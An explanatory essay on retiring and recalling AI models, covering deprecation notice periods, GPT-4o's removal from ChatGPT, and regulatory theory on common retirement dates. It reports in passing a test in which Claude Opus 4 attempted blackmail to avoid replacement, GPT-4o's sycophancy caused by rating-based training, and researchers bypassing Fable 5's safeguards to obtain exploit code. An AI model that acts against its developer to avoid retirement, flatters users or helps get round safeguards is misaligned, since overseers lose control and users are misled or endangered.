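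An error stops the customer's software, but the customer finds out immediately. Rerouting keeps most software running, but on a model the customer may never have tested, and it can change the bill. From 15 December, Google plans to route requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which costs the same $20 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) but can use more of them on complex tasks. If a task that took 10,000 output tokens on Argon takes 15,000 on Carbon, its output cost rises from $0.20 to $0.30.

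### Notice periods

OpenAI promises the longest notice of the three companies, although it reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it.

| Developer | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models; three months for specialised variants and image models; possibly only two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
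| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews; advance notice of no fixed length for stable models |

Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which models might shut down, and Google promises to confirm the exact dates later. Amazon's cloud service and one of Google's also offer Claude models on their own retirement schedules, so a version that Anthropic has retired may still be available through them.

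These terms are company policies, which companies can change. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, three times the present minimum. The notice given in practice has varied widely.

| Model and route | Notice given | Closed or rerouted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Opus 4, API | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
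| GPT-5, API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o, API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, API | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, API | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI gave programmers three months' notice for GPT-4o, half the notice it promises for generally available models. It cited no safety or compliance concern. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a generally available model on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it announced the model's deprecation and began rerouting requests the same day.

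Anthropic names the earliest date it might retire each current model, which gives customers more certainty. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and will not retire it before 9 June 2027.

British train operators had more than five years' notice of the slam-door ban, but they had to buy or rebuild carriages. Changing the model's name in a program takes minutes. Most of the work is checking that the new model does the job as well. OpenAI advises customers to do this by sending typical requests to both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. This may take an afternoon for a small program, but it could take months for a hospital that has validated its software on one version.

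Developers give mainly commercial reasons for these retirements. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. In September 2026 Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who already used them, also to save capacity. This form of grandfathering lasted about ten weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

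Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, describes people who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, then lost it without notice. They found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex professional tasks. Paying customers also objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their tools. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes others who had used GPT-4o as a companion or in place of a therapist and called its successors cold.

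OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. But in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

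OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the second removal, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth and creativity users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI may have counted all ChatGPT users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o without a subscription.

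Existing conversations moved to newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Programmers could keep using it through the API, where access is due to end eleven months after its removal from ChatGPT.

The GPT-4o versions that remained in the API were of limited help to the protesters, because they dated from August and November 2024 and people had campaigned to keep the later version used in ChatGPT. Programmers could reach that version only through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI closed on 17 February 2026. OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of it, so it disappeared from both ChatGPT and the API within four days.

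Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them by theme, reason and demand. Keeping access was only one of the concerns. Many posts were about changes in the model's behaviour while it was still in service, or about whether the replacement was adequate. The study is good evidence of why some users objected. But people who preferred GPT-5, or did not care, had little reason to use the hashtag, so the study gives little indication of how many users objected.

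Some people thought the protest showed that GPT-4o was unsafe. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, believed training had made the model prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is a reasonable warning against treating popularity as evidence of safety. It does not address the complaint of customers who had lost a working tool, which would have been the same if the model had been cold and blunt.

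It is also hard to tell whether safety played a part in GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, but it attributed the removal to low usage and better alternatives. A user who wanted to contest the decision would have needed to know which reason mattered, because customers can judge for themselves whether the alternatives are better, but evidence of harm might justify removing a model they still prefer.

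### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because of its behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

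The company traced the fault to a combination of changes in training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

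By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been fully deployed for about four days. OpenAI made the decision itself, without an order from a regulator.

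Tests before release had mostly been favourable. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. A few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

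The US government caused the other withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore complied by suspending both models for everyone.

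The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail.

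Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, because they could get the same help from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after government approval on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives a shorter duration than Anthropic's dates indicate.

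Anthropic retrofitted Fable 5 with a new classifier before returning it to service. The classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

A short suspension was defensible while officials did not know how far the bypass reached, since a broader bypass might have exposed the abilities of Mythos 5. The model was also only three days old, so few customers had probably come to depend on it. The same order a year later would have been much more disruptive. The choice of legal tool is harder to defend, because a rule about nationality does not address whether the safeguards work, and a domestic attacker could have used the same bypass.

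### Preserving retired models

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date.

The company gives several reasons. Users lose models they value, and researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. Retirement might also harm the models themselves, if they have interests that matter morally, and a model might act against its developer to avoid being retired. In a fictional test scenario published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail when it faced replacement.

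Preserving a model's weights makes a mistaken retirement reversible, unlike scrapping a tanker. It also keeps evidence for investigating harm the model caused while in use. But the weights alone may not reproduce the old service, which also depended on its instructions, safety classifiers and other software. Customers and outside researchers cannot use the archive until Anthropic gives them access. An archive of a dangerous model must also be secure, because a thief could run the weights without any of the safeguards on Anthropic's servers.

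### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can copy and modify its files. The developer does not know where all the copies are and cannot switch them off or update them to make them safer. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests.

Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models, was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon researchers' results. Suspending Fable 5, a hosted model, could not remove that ability from copies of other models that people had already downloaded.

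Websites that distribute open-weight models can still delete the files, and cloud companies can stop running them for customers. This would affect many ordinary users, who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. These steps work less well against a determined attacker, who may have kept a copy or can find one under another name. Modified copies are harder for websites to recognise, because even a small change to the weights produces a different file.

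A developer can use its licence to forbid certain uses, or to end permission if a user breaks the terms. Some licences, such as the widely used Apache 2.0, rule out a general recall because they grant rights that the developer cannot normally revoke. Even a revocable licence is useful mainly against identifiable companies that worry about being sued.

Releasing a better model may lead more people to switch than banning the old one would, particularly if the new one is cheaper to run. But someone who wants the old model because its safeguards are weak has no reason to switch.

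Regulators could also ban businesses from using an open-weight model after a certain date. Countries could similarly turn single-hull tankers away from their ports, even though they didn't control where else the ships went. A bank or hospital would probably comply with such a ban, and an inspector could check its systems, but a person running the model at home would be very hard to find.

### Proposals for compulsory withdrawal

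Proposals for compulsory withdrawal have focused on powers to stop dangerous models rather than on dates for retiring old ones. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The European Commission's power to request a withdrawal or recall is already law, but it too applies case by case.

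After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily other people could find it.

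On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models gave the same results. A government using this framework might have asked for a better classifier without first suspending the model. But Anthropic proposes the scores mainly as a guide to how quickly developers should apply fixes, and sets no score at which a model must be withdrawn. The framework also leaves out how many people use the model, which affects both the possible harm and how much would be lost by stopping it.

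Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models, with a lasting, transparent process for government involvement in releases. This would address the main weakness of the June order. It would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because its competitors kept selling their models while Fable 5 was suspended.

### Objections to forcing a model out of service

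The most immediate objection to compulsory retirement is that other companies' services depend on the model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of Make, a service for automating office tasks, that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date until they chose a replacement. Those customers had two months' notice from Anthropic. An emergency recall would give them none, and some might not know which model their software used.

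Companies that have adapted a model lose more when it is retired. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, on the same day as the underlying model. Customers then have to repeat the training on another model, but OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning to more and more of them since May 2026. Some customers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. A compulsory retirement would have to forbid this if the model itself were dangerous, but an exemption might be sensible if the danger came only from public use.

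Researchers may need the exact model version used in an earlier study to repeat it. Wu classified the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. After that, another researcher could obtain the same posts and follow the same instructions but would have to use a different model. If the results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the original classification was wrong or the change of model caused the difference. Developers that preserve a model's weights could solve this by giving approved researchers access, which would carry little risk for most models.

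The replacement may also have faults. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to a model that people already used, and it passed most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI could correct the mistake in about a day because it still had the previous version ready to run. If a law had required OpenAI to delete that version when the update came out, users would have had the worse model until OpenAI trained another. This is a strong argument for keeping the old version in reserve for a while, but a weaker one for keeping it on sale, since restoring it did not depend on customers still using it.

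## Why regulators set a common date

Most existing and proposed government powers over AI models let officials act against one model at a time. To set a common date, officials have to decide once, in advance, for a whole class. Economists and legal scholars have studied the choice between these approaches mainly in pollution control, banking and transport, and many of their arguments apply to old equipment of any kind.

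### Rules and standards

In legal theory, a fixed retirement date is a rule and reasonable practicability is a standard, in the legal sense rather than that of a technical specification. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Officials settle what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or regulator fills in the detail of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write but less to apply, and it suits situations that recur often in similar form.

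Suppose officials would spend £500,000 working out a rule, after which an inspector could check each item for £100. Under a standard, each item would need its own £5,000 assessment. The number of items at which the rule becomes cheaper is:

£500,000 ÷ (£5,000 − £100) = 102

This reasoning fits small iron gas mains well, because there are many similar pipes and examining each one is expensive. It fits slam-door trains less well, because the three companies that ran the commuter fleet could each have assessed hundreds of carriages together. Saving on assessments was therefore probably not the main reason for the ban.

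A rule is also less accurate than good case-by-case judgement, because it covers some harmless items and misses some dangerous ones. The ban on hinged doors covers both a crowded commuter train and a heritage train with stewards at its doors. Officials can reduce such errors by adding detail, and Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from the choice between a rule and a standard. The tanker schedule set deadlines by a ship's size, cargo, design and year of delivery, but it was still a rule because an owner could look up the deadline.

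Kaplow assumed that everyone knows what compliance costs, but often only the owner does. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a safety measure that is worth its cost at some firms and not at others. The regulator must ask the same of every firm. If it sets a rule, it has to guess how many firms have low costs. On their assumptions, a rule requiring the measure is worthwhile if the share of low-cost firms is greater than:

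(high cost − benefit) ÷ (high cost − low cost)

If the measure brings a benefit of £60,000 at each firm and costs either £30,000 or £120,000, the rule is worthwhile when more than two-thirds of firms have the lower cost.

With a standard, the regulator can watch what firms do and infer their costs before committing itself. This often works when there are many small firms. A single large firm, however, has a reason to do too little, because correcting the shortfall later costs more than doing the work at the outset, and the regulator may decide it is no longer worthwhile. A rule prevents this tactic because the regulator commits itself before firms act.

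The model fits the British test of reasonable practicability only by analogy, since that test can require different things of different owners. British Rail resembles the model's single large firm in one respect, because the high cost of altering its weak carriages gave it a strong case for leaving them alone, though nobody has shown that it kept them to influence its regulator. The heritage railways show the value of information from firms' actions. ORR based its estimate of the cost of central locking on operators that had already started fitting it, which it could not have done when the ban was new.

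### Why owners keep old equipment

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the theory and evidence on grandfathering, mostly from American pollution law. It finds that owners keep old equipment longer because stricter rules for new equipment make it more expensive.

In the simplest version of the theory, upkeep costs rise as a machine ages, and a firm runs it until upkeep takes all of its revenue. If new machines become more expensive, fewer firms buy them and the price of what they produce rises. The old machines then earn more and are worth keeping for longer. If upkeep starts at nothing and rises by a fixed amount each year, and interest is ignored, the most profitable life in years is:

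√(2 × price of a new machine ÷ yearly rise in upkeep)

Ignoring interest and resale value, an owner minimises average yearly cost by replacing a machine after √(2 × price ÷ yearly rise in upkeep) years. For a £200,000 machine whose upkeep rises by £1,000 a year, that is √400, or 20 years. If a new safety rule makes new machines safer but adds £42,000 to their price, the figure becomes √484, or 22 years, so owners keep the old machines running for two more years.

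Stavins cites Gruenspecht's study of the 1981 American car emission standards. The standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years, and drivers kept their older, dirtier cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. After six years, emissions of all three pollutants were below the level expected without the standards.

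Power stations last much longer than cars, so delays in replacing them matter more. One study in the review found that regulation raised the average age of American plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. The same study mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions, although another concluded that the delay had harmed the environment. The evidence that grandfathering delays replacement is therefore stronger than the evidence that the delay harms the environment.

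American law also applied the new-plant rules to an old plant if its owner modified it in a way that increased emissions. Stavins reports that this discouraged owners from making old plants more efficient. The significant-change test in the EU's AI Act may have a similar effect.

The tanker rules of 1992 limited this problem by combining the double-hull requirement for new ships with an age limit for old ones.

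### Repeated claims of a short remaining life

As the hypothetical train fleet showed, an owner under the British general duty can put off a retrofit by repeatedly claiming that the equipment has only a few years left. A second example shows how much this can cost in lives. Suppose a unit carries a yearly fatality risk of 0.002, the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million and the disproportion factor is 3. An upgrade that removes the risk costs £60,000. The weighted benefit of the upgrade each year is:

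0.002 × £2 million × 3 = £12,000

| Remaining life claimed | Weighted benefit | Must the owner upgrade? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £36,000 | No |
| 5 years | £60,000 | Yes, but only just |
| 15 years | £180,000 | Yes |

An owner who admits to planning fifteen more years of use must pay for the upgrade, but an owner who claims to need only three more years, five times in a row, would avoid the upgrade for all fifteen.

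With 1,000 such units, the fifteen-year delay would lead to an expected 30 deaths. Upgrading them all at the start would have cost £60 million, or £2 million for each life saved. The benefit would therefore have just covered the cost, even without the disproportion factor.

Averaging the figures by year, which HSE calls annualisation, doesn't solve the problem. The weighted benefit would be £12,000 a year for both owners, but the cost would be £20,000 a year for the owner whose equipment has three years left and £4,000 a year for the owner whose equipment has fifteen. HSE also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different inputs. If owners had to vary the equipment's remaining life, an inspector would see that the answer changes at five years.

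An owner who keeps postponing retirement also delays safety improvements that regulators count on. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen, says that larger reductions in some risks may come when plant reaches the end of its useful life.

Under its October 2025 guidance, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to make an improvement if the end date is "irrevocably fixed", typically within ten years. It also expects the remaining life to be short compared with the design life, and the owner to keep monitoring the plant. An owner in the example could claim three years only once, and would have to close the unit when they ended. This suits an industry with a few closely supervised sites, but a regulator would find it much harder to negotiate and police thousands of individual closing dates.

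A common date determines when the whole class of equipment must be retired. It also makes some owners' claims that their equipment will soon be retired true. If a ban begins in three years, the owner in the example can justifiably refuse an upgrade that would be useful only until then. Bringing forward the withdrawal of slam-door trains weakened the case for the cup-and-cone device for the same reason.

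A yearly charge could also discourage false claims without a ban. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a tax lets firms act on costs that only they know. If the charge were £12,000 a year for each unit without the upgrade, an owner would pay £36,000 per unit over three years but £180,000 over fifteen. An owner who expected to keep a unit that long would do better to upgrade at once, and the regulator would not need to know the owner's plans. But a rich owner could keep paying while the danger continued, and ministers might struggle to defend the charge after a fatal accident.

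### Other reasons for a common date

A single date is easier to justify if the danger comes from the design rather than from wear. NOPSEMA's *Ageing assets and life extension* (2026), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, stresses that ageing is about equipment's condition, not how old it is, and that old equipment is not necessarily unsafe. This is a good objection to retiring a sound tanker because of its year of delivery, but a weak one to the slam-door ban, since a passenger could open even a perfectly maintained door while the train was at full speed.

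The owner also needs something better to buy. After the Clapham collision, the public inquiry recommended that British Rail fit automatic train protection to much of its network within five years. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) reports that the infrastructure company Railtrack chose the simpler TPWS in 1999, expecting it to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of automatic train protection. A binding deadline in the early 1990s would probably have committed the railway to the more expensive system. The government set a date for TPWS once this cheaper system was available.

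Fairness between competitors is another argument for a common date, because a firm that upgrades alone may lose customers to cheaper rivals. An exemption can create the same unfair advantage, as Locomotive Services found with West Coast Railways. But the same deadline can cost some firms far more than others. Stavins notes that a firm may support a costly rule if it expects its rivals to suffer more. The owner of a new double-hull fleet, for example, would gain if other owners had to retire their single-hull ships early. Support from part of an industry is therefore weak evidence that a date is fair.

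A date should also give suppliers enough certainty to expand production. A train builder can plan to replace a fleet that must be retired in five years, but can't plan around orders that each operator may put off. The evidence for this is mixed. British operators were slow to order replacements for slam-door trains even with a date in force, because their franchises were due to end too soon. Suppliers also have to believe that the date won't change. Governments changed the main tanker deadlines twice in under three years, although both changes brought orders forward for builders of double-hull ships.

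Public pressure after an accident often decides when a government acts. According to Evans, the United States had long rejected positive train control, its version of automatic train protection, as poor value. After collisions at Graniteville in 2005 and Chatsworth in 2008 killed a total of 34 people, Congress ordered railways in 2008 to install the system, with an original deadline of the end of 2015. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated the costs at $13.2 billion and the safety benefits at $674 million, or 5% of the costs. It said Congress had in effect set its own value on the system.

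Public pressure after an accident can make a government spend too much, but it can also overcome a bias towards spending too little. Stavins points out that existing owners can organise against a rule more easily than future buyers, who do not yet know who they are. In the 1960s, Californian car owners defeated a requirement to retrofit emission controls. An accident gives the potential victims of old equipment similar influence, although officials can learn little from it about how often such accidents will happen.

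### The case against common dates

The most serious objection is that dates lead to heavy spending on small risks. The cup-and-cone device would have cost several times the value of the lives it saved. Evans estimates that TPWS, which the government required in the same Regulations, cost £550 million and brought safety benefits of £99 million, a ratio of 0.18. (He did not calculate a ratio for withdrawing the carriages.)

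One reply is that officials set too low a value on lives. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) gives some support for this. In 1988 the British government valued preventing a road death at £500,000, although the median answers in its own survey pointed to about £890,000. It chose the lower figure to avoid giving safety much more weight relative to faster journeys. The survey also had problems. Over a third of the people who gave an amount above zero offered the same sum for a small reduction in risk as for a larger one.

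By Evans's figures, the value placed on prevented casualties would have to be nearly nine times higher for TPWS to break even, and about 27 times higher for positive train control. TPWS also prevented damage and disruption worth £40 million, which left £510 million of its cost to be covered by prevented casualties valued at £59 million. Correcting for undervaluation on the scale of the 1988 decision would not close either gap.

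Riddington and colleagues reply instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles rare disasters badly. British Rail had left the potential cost of a catastrophe out of its calculations because it had no agreed way to include it. The researchers simulated a 25-year period 1,000 times for the line between Paddington and Didcot, drawing the number and severity of accidents at random each time. Automatic train protection was worth its cost in more than half of these simulations.

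The method shows how misleading a quiet period can be. If a line has an accident every twenty years on average, the chance of none in 25 years is:

e^(−25 ÷ 20) = 0.29

So a railway could easily go 25 years without an accident and wrongly conclude that it did not need the equipment. But the result for automatic train protection is less convincing than the method, because two serious crashes had already happened on this stretch, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the network. The researchers also argued for a higher value of life than the £1.34 million Railtrack suggested. Evans reports that three major British studies found no case for valuing a death more highly just because it happens in a large accident.

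A date can also lead people to switch to something more dangerous. In April 2002 a rail industry report considered a faster timetable for advanced train protection, which a public inquiry had recommended. According to Riddington and colleagues, the report concluded that the faster timetable would cause more deaths because passengers would move to the roads. It put the cost at £75 million for each life saved, partly because the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) would already have prevented many of the accidents. The government accepted the argument.

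Evans and a colleague, Addison, later tested a version of this claim. They assumed that higher fares would pay for a system like automatic train protection, and found that some passengers would switch to cars but with little effect on overall safety. This finding is reassuring about fares, but it is less relevant to a deadline that takes trains out of service before replacements arrive, because passengers could then have no train to catch.

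*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn HSE guide for inspectors, shows how an owner should treat risks of this kind. If a factory stores a chemical in drums instead of one large tank, its neighbours are safer but the workers who change the drums face more danger. The owner must subtract the added risk from the benefit, but only to the extent that the owner controls that risk. A train operator would therefore probably not have to count road deaths among its former passengers. A government setting a date for every operator can and should count those deaths.

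An approaching deadline may also discourage maintenance. Suppose an overhaul costs £20,000 and saves £4,000 a year in repairs. It pays for itself after five years, so an owner with a deadline in four years would lose money on it. If the overhaul would also make the equipment safer, an owner who skips it because of the deadline leaves the equipment more dangerous in its final years.

It is unclear how often owners neglect equipment for this reason. Stavins's review describes owners of grandfathered power stations who put off maintenance because it might count as a modification and bring the stations under the new-plant rules, which suggests that some neglect would occur even without a retirement date. Regulators can also guard against neglect. The general duty still applies until the deadline, ageing tankers had to pass special inspections, and a British gas company loses its legal defence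 if it ignores a main it should know is dangerous.

Shortages are a more predictable problem. Staged dates can ease the strain on manufacturers, as they did for the shipyards that built tankers, but they may not remove other bottlenecks, such as the lack of electrical power for new trains in south London. More notice helps only if somebody uses the time to fix the problem. In its 2013 revision of the gas mains programme, HSE instead kept the date but applied it to fewer pipes.

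If shortages occur, the government may have to extend the deadline. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator always enforces its rules, but a real government may be unwilling to enforce them when the public would suffer. ORR could stop a tourist train in the Highlands, but halting hundreds of commuter carriages would have been much harder. Owners who expect an extension have less reason to order replacements, which makes a shortage, and therefore an extension, more likely.

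Repeated extensions can bring back the problem the date was meant to solve. In the earlier example, five three-year extensions would allow the same fifteen years of use as five short-life claims. The regulator would at least have to approve each extension openly and could attach conditions. ORR's offer of more time to heritage operators depended on a dated programme for fitting the locks, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules even for companies that had done nothing to prepare.
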